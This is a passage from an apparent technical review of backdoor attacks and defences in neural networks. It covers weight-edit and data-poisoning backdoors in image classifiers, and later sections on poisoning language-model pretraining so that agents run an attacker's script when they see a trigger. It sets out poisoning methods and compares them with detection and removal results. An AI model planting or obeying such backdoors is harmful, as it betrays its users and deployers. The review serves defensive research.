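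| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before / after the attack | Attack success | Same trigger on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% / 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% / 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% / 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% / 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% / 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
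| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% / 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7% / 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% / 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% / 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

Most of the attack's success comes from the edit to the weights. Success varies a lot between runs on traffic signs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

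Choudhary and colleagues report that three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing backdoored models from reference models, which they call close to random guessing. Their results, added together, show that Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 reference models, FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. FeatureRE flagged nearly all the ConvNets and no other models, so it was responding to the architecture and not to the backdoor. UNICORN may have detected a weak signal. The test included no models with an ordinary, detectable backdoor, so it doesn't show that the detectors were working properly on these networks.

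Eggen and colleagues object to comparing the backdoored model with a noise-perturbed copy of the trained model, because training would not naturally produce the copy's weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that any sound detector must classify the copy as clean, since it gives the same answer as the original on 97% to 99.97% of test images, and that a detector that can't distinguish the copy from the backdoored model must therefore misclassify one of them.

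That argument works against a detector that has to be right about every possible clean model. A website that hosts models only needs a detector that works on the models people actually upload. Few honest developers add random noise to finished weights, so a test that flagged the noise would catch the attack and raise few false alarms. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, though nobody has shown that one exists.

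Comparing accuracy is an even simpler test. The reference model's accuracy stays within 0.24 points of the original's, but the backdoored ResNet-18 loses nine points on SVHN. A defender who knows what accuracy to expect could often tell the two models apart, although under the theorem no efficient test should be able to. The vision transformers lose at most 1.4 points, so this test would be much less useful against them.

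The explanation is probably the size of $\theta$. The hardness assumption requires $\theta$ to be small compared with

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $t$ the number of edited neurons. In the example with the random network, this expression is 3.0 and $\theta$ is 1. In the ten-class ResNet-18 models, the expression is about 17, but the reported settings put $\theta$ above 9,000, more than 500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues argue that $\theta$ doesn't grow faster than $k$ as layers get wider, which fits an asymptotic theorem but doesn't help at 512 inputs.

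At these settings, a defender with the original weights could probably see the backdoor. The noise vector $\eta$ has a length of about $\sqrt{512}\,\tau \approx 23\tau$, while the length of $\xi s$ is typically about $96\tau$, so subtracting the original weights would leave ten vectors, most of them close to a single line. The theorem is supposed to hold even when the defender knows $w$, so the experiments don't show a working attack that is covered by the proof.

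After 20 epochs of fine-tuning the edited layers on a clean set about 1% the size of the training set, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet and vision transformer. On ResNet-18, its success rate fell to 40.3% for CIFAR-10 and 3.1% for SVHN.

### Amplifying a direction the network already uses

Any classifier that can tell deer from horses must have a direction in latent space that separates them. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens that direction instead of adding noise or choosing a random one.

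They insert an extra linear layer before the output layer and train the network normally. They then fit a simple linear classifier to distinguish the source class from the target class in that layer, take the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and keep the largest 10% of its entries. This is the key $\nu$. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the layer's trained weights $W$, they compute a matrix $L$ such that $LL^\top = \sigma^2 I + \theta\nu\nu^\top$ and replace the weights with

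$$\hat W = \frac{L}{\sigma}\,W$$

If the entries of $W$ were independent normal variables, this would produce weights with the same distribution as the attacker's in the random network, apart from scale. Finally, the attacker merges the extra layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks normal, and optimises a trigger that pushes images of the source class along $\nu$.

Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable. The sparse PCA assumption no longer applies because it depends on $\nu$ being unknown, and here a defender could estimate $\nu$ by fitting the same kind of linear classifier. Eggen and colleagues argue that detection is still impractical because training also creates directions with unusually high variance, so a planted one looks like a learned feature. They acknowledge that they have no proof and no rule for how small $\theta$ must be.

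An obvious test would be to train some clean models and measure how strongly the last layer normally responds along each of these directions. With ten classes, there are only 45 pairs to check. Eggen and colleagues rule out this test by assuming that the customer lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train a clean model. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who outsources the whole job, but the models in their paper needed only five epochs of fine-tuning from publicly available weights.

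They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. On average, the attack succeeded on 93% of triggered images in the backdoored models, and the same triggers succeeded on 53% in the clean models. The highest rate in a clean model was 96%, for triggers meant to make a vision transformer classify fat tissue as background. More than half of the average success rate therefore didn't require changing the weights. The true share may be higher, because they optimised each trigger on the backdoored model rather than the clean one.

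The change to the weights matters for some pairs of classes. A vision transformer classified none of the triggered basophils, a type of white blood cell, as eosinophils before the attack and 89% of them after it. In a ResNet-18, for the same pair, a very weak spike of $\theta = 0.01$ gave a success rate of 24%, close to the clean model's 19%. Raising $\theta$ to 0.025 increased the success rate to 88% with no loss of accuracy.

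The backdoor caused a negligible loss of clean accuracy in most of the vision transformers, but accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.89 in one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.93 to 0.84 in another on tissue images. Eggen and colleagues call the loss negligible, but a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice either drop.

### How the amplified backdoor fared against defences

Eggen and colleagues tried pruning, clipping large weights and adding random noise to the weights, and stopped each once clean accuracy had fallen by about five points. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Some of these results look quite different when compared with the clean-model figures. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the 16 combinations.

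| Network | Source → target | Clean model | Backdoored | Pruning | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | Deer → horse | 64% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Vision transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
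| Vision transformer | Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | 88% | 99% | 99% | 81% | 74% |
| Vision transformer | Fat tissue → background | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A repair can't be expected to lower the attack's success rate below what the trigger achieves on a clean model. For erythroblasts, clipping and noise brought the rate to within six percentage points of that level, so they removed most of what the backdoor had added. Clipping did the same for lymphocytes. For carcinomas, both brought the rate below the clean model's. The basophil results are much better evidence that the backdoor survives repair, because the trigger has little or no effect on a clean model and the attack still succeeded at least 73% of the time after every repair in the table.

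Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations, but this is weak evidence about the weights because the attack redirects only one class. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of a single image, found effective triggers for many classes and didn't reliably identify the true target. This would be expected if clean networks already have many directions that work as triggers.

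### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, choose a random number $u$ and use

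$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

The three calls are all correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with fresh values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if $P$ is always wrong on $x + y$ itself.

The same method works on a model if the defender can calculate the correct answer at one input from the answers at others. When the true labels are close to a linear function, the label of a suspect input $x^*$ is a fixed combination of the labels of random points. The defender chooses these points so that each looks like an ordinary input by itself. The model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs to pass the customer's tests, so it will probably answer these correctly even if $x^*$ triggers a backdoor.

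This differs from randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of $x^*$. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$ while barely affecting average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing in 2022 but warned that the noise must be much larger than the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless on clean inputs.

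The 2024 removal method needs only query access to the model and assumes nothing about it that the defender can't check, but it does make assumptions about the true labels. The global version produces a complete clean model if the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. The local version needs less computation and gives a clean answer for one input at a time, if the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every possible distribution of data.

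In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a different setting, in which the defender can read the model and the input is chosen at random. They too found that defence is possible in principle but computationally hard in general. Decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs are an exception, because defending one is faster than learning it from scratch. This matters because a defender with enough compute to train a new model wouldn't need the suspect one.

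Image classification doesn't fit these assumptions well. Nobody knows a simple formula for working out whether an image should be labelled "cat" from the labels of random other images, and if labels were nearly linear in the pixels, classifying images wouldn't require a deep network. So the removal results don't yet provide a defence for the CIFAR-10 classifiers that the two 2026 teams attacked.

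## Backdoors that survive the later training of a pretrained model

A defender fine-tunes a suspect model to repair it, but many people retrain a downloaded model to make it do a different job. A company might take a network that recognises celebrities and train it to recognise its own employees. This is transfer learning, in which the downloaded network is called the teacher and the network built from it is called the student. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the teacher doesn't control this later training, which uses data the attacker hasn't seen and often a new set of classes.

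Some of these backdoors are called latent backdoors, a term that *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses for a backdoor that is incomplete in the teacher model and becomes active only in a student model. In "latent stealth", the word instead refers to where triggered inputs lie in a hidden layer, and a backdoor can be latent in one sense but not the other.

### Tying the trigger to a feature

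The builder of a student model usually copies every layer of the teacher except the output layer, adds a new output layer, and trains only the last few layers, keeping the rest frozen. Replacing the output layer destroys an ordinary backdoor's link between the trigger and one of the teacher's output classes. Yao and colleagues instead link the trigger to the activations that the target class produces in a hidden layer $K_t$, which they expect the student's builder to freeze.

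Suppose the target is an employee who isn't among the teacher's celebrities. The attacker collects photographs of this person and temporarily retrains the teacher to recognise them. They then compute a pattern for a small square in the corner of the image, so that anyone's photograph with the square produces activations like the employee's. Next they adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K_t}(T(x)),\, \phi\big)$$

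where $F_\theta^{K_t}$ gives the activations of layer $K_t$, $\phi$ is the average of these activations over the employee's clean photographs, and $D$ is the mean squared difference. Finally, the attacker puts the original output layer back. The released teacher has no class for the employee, so a trigger search has no target class to find.

When the company adds the employee as a class, the new layers learn to recognise activations near $\phi$. Triggered images produce almost the same activations, so the company completes the backdoor using only clean data. Yao and colleagues present this argument as a lemma, but it holds exactly only if the activations are identical, because later layers can amplify small differences.

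In experiments, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target. With a single image, success ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. The attack also reached 100% using phone photographs of American stop signs. The attacker can also target several people who may or may not become classes later. With nine politicians as targets in one teacher, the success rate was still 60%.

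On three of the tasks, the students' clean accuracy was comparable to that of students built from a clean teacher. On faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, though Yao and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable. The trigger is also easy to see, since it covers 4% of the image.

Neural Cleanse, run on an infected student, reconstructed a trigger that looked nothing like the real one. Inspecting the student's training data wouldn't help either, because none of it contains the trigger. But in the face-recognition test, where the attacker tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16, the attack's success rate fell to 0% whenever the student's builder trained any earlier layer. Training an earlier layer probably moves the target class's activations without moving the triggered ones to match, which is also why feature shift tuning works. Yao and colleagues point out that the student's builder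 often has too little data to retrain every layer without losing accuracy.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) also exploit frozen layers, but they start from a clean pretrained network and poison its fine-tuning data. The poisoned images have correct labels and don't contain the trigger.

The attacker pastes a patch onto an image from the source class to get $\tilde s$. They then take an image $t$ from the target class and look for a slightly altered version $z$ that solves

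$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde s)\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z-t\|_\infty < 16 \text{ grey levels}$$

where $f$ here gives the activations of a late hidden layer. The result still looks like $t$, but its latent representation is close to that of the patched source image. The victim's training teaches the output layer to put $z$ in the target class. If $w$ is that class's row of weights, then

$$|w\cdot f(z) - w\cdot f(\tilde s)| \le \|w\|\,\|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|$$

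so the patched image gets nearly the same score, although the victim has never trained on an image with the patch.

A poisoned image made this way might work for only one source image and one patch position, so Saha and colleagues optimise 100 poisoned images together. At each step they draw new source images, paste the patch at random positions, and pair each poisoned image with a nearby patched one.

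They tested the attack on classifiers for pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class. A patch covering less than 2% of the image lowered accuracy on new images from the source class from 98% to 40%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack is much weaker than most others, but it can still do considerable harm.

Spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned images, which is a little surprising because the attack is designed to move them away from the clean images of the target class. SPECTRE, which appeared two years later, would be a harder test. The attack relies on the attacker knowing $f$ and on the victim not changing it much.

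### Simulating the victim's fine-tuning

An attacker who expects the victim to retrain the whole network can simulate that training in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, start with poisoned weights $\theta_p$ and take $k$ ordinary training steps on a public dataset:

$$\theta_{p,i} = \theta_{p,i-1} - \alpha \nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_{p,i-1}}(x), y\big)$$

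The result, $\theta'_p$, is a guess at what the model will look like after the victim has fine-tuned it. The attacker then adjusts $\theta_p$ and the trigger $\delta$ to minimise

$$L\big(f_{\theta'_p}(x+\delta), t\big) + \lambda_u L\big(f_{\theta'_p}(x), y\big) + \lambda_s D_{KL}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta_p)\big)$$

where $t$ is the target class. The first term makes the trigger work after fine-tuning, and the second preserves clean accuracy. The third compares the class probabilities $P$ of the poisoned model before fine-tuning with those of a clean model $\theta_c$. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 10 grey levels.

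Li and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The attacker used only ImageNet, and the victim fine-tuned on one of five other datasets with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of triggered images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. On one dataset, the success rate was 96.5% when the victim retrained the whole network and at least 94% in every other setting they tried.

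It's unclear why the trigger does nothing before fine-tuning. The third term of the objective involves only clean images, and an ordinary BadNets model could satisfy it while responding to its trigger immediately. Yet when Li and colleagues removed this term, the attack's success rate before fine-tuning rose from 0.3% to 99.2%. Perhaps the term's large weight ($\lambda_s = 15$) keeps the whole model close to the clean one, but they didn't test this.

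Li and colleagues say the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's task. But they used the first class of each downstream dataset as the target, so the attacker presumably has to anticipate at least one class.

The model evaded all seven detectors tested, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Li and colleagues explain that these methods are designed to find active backdoors, and this one is inactive until fine-tuning. A model-sharing website therefore has good reason not to rely on them, but a victim could run the same tests after fine-tuning. The paper gives only one pass or fail per detector, so it doesn't show how well a later scan would work. Its map of the outputs after fine-tuning shows the triggered images in a single tight cluster, which a defence that looks for distinct groups might find.

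### Planting a backdoor and then suppressing it

*Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack from November 2026 with three separate stages. The attacker first fine-tunes ten copies of a clean pretrained network and computes a trigger, limited to 8 grey levels, that works on all of them but not on the original. They then train the network on both the expected downstream task and the backdoor. Finally, they suppress the backdoor with the penalty

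$$\max\big(0,\; 2 + z_t - \max_{k\neq t} z_k\big)$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ on a triggered image. The penalty is zero only when some other class beats the target class by at least 2.

The team tested the attack on house numbers, aerial photographs in 45 classes, and images of tissue with or without a tumour. The attacker and the victim used different images from the same source, and the victim retrained the whole network. The last column gives the best result among earlier attacks with a chosen target class.

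| Network and task | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Best earlier attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 0.0% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, tissue | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CLIP, tissue | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The large improvements are on the aerial photographs. Yao and colleagues' attack, which relies on frozen layers, succeeded only 2% of the time there.

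The success rate on tissue images overstates the backdoor's effect because it includes images that already belong to the target class, "no tumour". An accurate model without a backdoor would therefore score about 50%. In a test on tissue from another hospital, ResNet-50 put 91.9% of triggered images in the target class, but the trigger flipped the prediction for only 71.8% of the tumour images.

The "before" column is also weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden. On the aerial photographs, the suppressed ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 2.1%, which is about chance for 45 classes. A model that can't yet classify the images won't reliably put triggered ones in a particular class.

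The team proves bounds on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but acknowledges that these bounds don't explain why the backdoor returns. The suppression stage, like the repairs that Min and colleagues studied, may leave the weights close to ones that make the trigger work, so that training on a related task undoes the suppression.

The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly well. With ResNet-50, an attacker who trained on one collection of aerial photographs could attack a victim who used another, and the trigger flipped 87.5% of eligible images to "parking lot". But when the attacker trained on house numbers and the victim on handwritten digits, the trigger flipped only 0.04% of images, even though both datasets have the same ten classes. The attack also failed when the victim's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker poisoned.

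### What works against it

Neural Cleanse flagged none of five suppressed ResNet-50 models and one of five fine-tuned ones, and in that one it flagged the wrong classes. Pruning a fine-tuned model lowered the attack's success from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell to 62%. Further training to recover the lost accuracy raised the attack's success to 48%.

MIMIC, a defence that retrains the network to imitate a reference model, reduced the attack's success rate to below 4%. After further training on clean data, the rate rose again to between 7% and 47%, depending on the reference model and on when the defender applied MIMIC. The 7% result required a genuinely clean reference model, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect model.

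CLIP-Inspector did much better. It reconstructs a trigger using images unrelated to the task, then uses that trigger to repair the model. Once adapted to this attack, it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%, with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. The reported test included no clean CLIP models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. CLIP-Inspector also works only on CLIP, so the attack's strongest results, on ResNet-50, have no comparable defence. *Dormant Backdoor* also attacks CLIP, so it would be an obvious next test for CLIP-Inspector.

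### Inconspicuous triggers in text

A reader can see every changed word in a text, unlike a change of one grey level in a pixel, so an inconspicuous trigger has to look like something a person might have written. The simplest text triggers are rare strings of characters, which work well but look odd. Syntactic triggers use a sentence structure instead of particular words. For example, a backdoor might activate on any request that opens with a conditional clause.

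Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, cite Hidden Killer (2021) as an early syntactic attack. Their own triggers include a formal, bureaucratic style, requests in French or Japanese, the names of certain towns, and a range of network addresses. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to misuse its tools, for instance by transferring money or deleting a file, when one of these triggers appeared. The attacks worked almost every time with the trigger and never without it.

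An attacker can also choose a trigger that is an ordinary string the victim is likely to type. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the folder name "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to insert anything once the model is in use.

### Poisoning the text a model learns from

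Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of web text, then train them further on smaller, more carefully chosen data. Earlier, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training may not remove a backdoor, but they planted theirs after pretraining. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four attacks on chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters, and three survived the later training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

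Hu and colleagues at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether such a backdoor could make an agent take an action. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attack succeeds if the model writes a command that would download and run the attacker's script. The Lazarus edit can also make a model write such a command.

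The experiment compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations imitate a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations state the rule as a fact in ordinary-looking documents, such as a note describing a software change. Declarations worked much better. With the folder name as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests after training on declarations and 3.2% after training on demonstrations.

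According to Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survives because later training can overwrite a learned way of replying but doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned about how to respond to the trigger. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they don't look like transcripts of an attack.

The next table shows the results for declarations after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

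| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Folder name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Folder name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and clean models never produced the command.

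### One try or 32

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 separate answers contains the command, so it overstates the risk in a single run. Someone who makes the request once faces a risk of about 51%, which is still alarming. For the rare string the gap is proportionally much larger, with 10.5% across 32 answers and 1.8% for a single answer.

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure on the grounds that an agent meets the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. But different users make different requests, while this measure repeats the same one. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare string, the success rate per try was 4.0%. If every request carried that same risk, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would be

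$$1 - (1-0.04)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

The actual share was 20%. Most requests never produced the command, and the rest produced it about one time in five. An attacker who reached 32 users with unrelated requests would therefore have about a 73% chance of at least one success. The 32-try figure is too high as an estimate of one user's risk and too low as an estimate of the attacker's chances across many users.

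Part of the difference between the two triggers, 50.9% versus 1.8%, may also come from the tasks. The requests with the folder name ask for help setting up a system, and one example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything.

They also don't report how often the models produce the command for similar setup requests with a different folder name. The models never did so on a standard set of command-line tasks, but those tasks are a different kind of request. The results show that the poisoned text caused the behaviour, but not how much of it depends on the word "anthropic".

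### How much poisoned text is enough

At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests to the largest model. It worked on 0.07% of individual tries, and these results come from a single training run. With 250 documents, the attack never worked for any trigger or model size tested. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant simpler, low-stakes backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Making an agent write one exact command after extensive further training is evidently harder.

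These results at low poisoning rates are noisy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training data included 50,000 poisoned documents (0.025%) reached 20.8% over 32 tries with the rare string. That is more than twice the best of the three runs at 0.1%, although the smaller training set may have contributed.

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The evidence is limited because they tested only three small models and kept the poisoned share constant. At their document length, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 documents. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 50 million documents, which an attacker would have to publish and get past the developer's filters. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler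 backdoors, the attacker would need far fewer.

Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run the command, so Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents are allowed to do and checking risky commands before they run.

### Removing backdoors from language models

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested this idea in 115 experiments on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

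Planting the second backdoor often erased the original. Huang and colleagues report that this happened in about 56% of cases, but their counts for the other outcomes add up to 44 of 115, which would leave 71, or 62%. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 cases and in part in 10. In the other 19, the original trigger now set off the response that the defender had planted. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original response never survived intact.

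Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack's success rate ended below 5%. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. Planting the defender's backdoor then erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the defender's backdoor brought the success rates of 19 of 21 below 5%.

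A model can stop acting on a trigger and still recognise it. In one version of the method, the defender trained the model to acknowledge the planted trigger but refuse the harmful action. The model then recognised that trigger every time and almost never acted on it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the hidden layers of one model cleaned with the other version. Further training might restore this backdoor, as it did in Min and colleagues' image classifiers, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

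*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others. It warns that attackers could design backdoors that affect activations differently from the ones defenders typically remove.

The method worked less well on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the defender had 27,500 clean examples. After clean fine-tuning, with or without pruning, the trigger still lowered the quality of the agent's answers by 29 to 30 points out of 100 on one set of questions and 23 to 24 on another. The defender also planted a second backdoor and unlearned it. The second backdoor's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, as intended, but longer unlearning did not consistently weaken the attacker's backdoor.

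## What stealth costs in attack strength and durability

A fainter trigger gives a network less to recognise, which can make the backdoor work less often. How much less depends mostly on what the attacker controls. An attacker who trains the model can shrink the trigger to about half a grey level with almost no loss of success. One who can only contribute training images usually loses some success, although choosing better triggers can recover much of the loss. Saving, compressing or cleaning an image can also destroy a faint trigger.

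### An attacker who trains the model

In LIRA's supplement, Doan and colleagues varied the perturbation budget. The attack nearly reached its maximum success rate at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ (0.51 grey levels), well under the default of 0.005. A larger budget made the attack easier to learn but barely raised its success rate.

The attack's success rate must fall at some point as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ the triggered image is identical to the clean one and no model can put the same image in two classes. But the fall apparently happens below half a grey level, where people can't see the trigger anyway. Latent stealth also lowers this attacker's success rate only slightly, since the Wasserstein backdoor succeeded about one percentage point less often than LIRA.

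### An attacker who can only poison data

Less visible triggers did worse under the same conditions in tests by Abad and colleagues, who trained more than 11,000 backdoored models while varying the trigger's size, position and colour and the poisoning rate. The victim in these tests starts with a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrains only its last part. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest success rates were 99% for a visible patch, 90% for Li and colleagues' encoder noise and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, the encoder noise reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%.

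Trigger size affected attack success more than the poisoning rate did. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, widening a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised success on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. Black patches in the corners of handwritten digits rarely worked because those corners are already black, so the patch was invisible but didn't change the image.

Part of the loss in attack strength comes from the frozen layers, which never learn to respond to a warp. Abad and colleagues found backdoors easier to plant when the victim trains more of the network. WaNet's training procedure, which the attacker controls, reached 99% attack success on CIFAR-10.

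Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, show how much the choice of trigger can recover. Their attack poisons ImageNet with a different noise pattern for each of its 1,000 classes, so the attacker can later choose any class as the target. It describes each class by a string of 50 bits, links classes with similar strings, and trains a graph network, which passes information along the links, to produce all the patterns together. For a pattern $T_c$ aimed at class $c$, the objective is

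$$(1-\beta)\,\max\big(0,\; p - \text{PSNR}\big) + \beta\, L\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x+T_c),\, c\big)$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is a pretrained classifier, $p$ is a PSNR limit in decibels and $\beta = 0.01$. The stealth term therefore has a weight of 0.99, which sounds as if attack strength hardly counted. But that term is zero once the PSNR reaches $p$, and from then on only the attack term affects training. The large weight just makes $p$ a nearly firm limit.

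The next table shows the effect of a stricter limit at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. The typical change is the root mean square corresponding to each limit.

| PSNR limit | Typical change in grey levels | Success, linked classes | Success, no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 12.8 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 dB | 10.2 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 dB | 8.1 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 6.4 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 5.1 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

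Reducing the trigger to less than half its strength destroys the attack without links, but lowers success by 11 points with them. The trade-off appears in both columns, but its size depends so much on how the attacker designs the triggers that the curve for one attack is a poor guide to another. Too many links also weaken the attack. When Lin and colleagues doubled the distance at which they connected classes, success at 30 dB fell to 77.6%.

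They also compared their attack with Univ, an earlier attack on all classes that blends in visible patterns.

| Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Univ | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The abstract reports success of up to 91.3% under poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but these figures come from different tests. The success rate was 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, and 91.3% at 0.62%.

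The less visible attack succeeds more often at every poisoning rate here, which seems to contradict the trade-off, but the two attacks differ in more than visibility. Lin and colleagues optimise their noise to fool a pretrained ResNet-18, and the victim in the table is also a ResNet-18, so some of the success might not need any poisoning. Their tables have no clean-model control. The unlinked triggers are some evidence against this explanation, because noise optimised for the same purpose succeeded only 1.7% of the time at 32 dB even after poisoning. When the victim was a vision transformer, success fell to 5.1% at the lowest poisoning rate and 75.4% at a rate of 0.62%.

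The attack also did badly on CIFAR-10, where its success rate was 23.3% with 0.16% of the images poisoned. That is about eight images per class, and the same number per class gave a 93.8% success rate on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 having only ten classes, too few for the triggers to reinforce each other.

"Imperceptible" overstates how well these triggers are hidden. The PSNR used was 30 dB, compared with at least 46 dB for LIRA's triggers. At 30 dB, the LPIPS score was 0.28, barely better than the 0.30 of Univ's visible patterns, and at 26 dB the SSIM was worse than Univ's. Lin and colleagues support the claim with these scores and some enlarged pictures, which are weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

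The backdoor survived fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet, though its success rate fell from 91.3% to 85.5% at the higher poisoning rate, and to 65.3% at the lowest. But in Abad and colleagues' models, two epochs of retraining removed most of the backdoor, whether the trigger was the encoder noise or WaNet. These backdoors were mainly in the few layers that the victim had trained, which may have made them easier to remove.

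### Rounding

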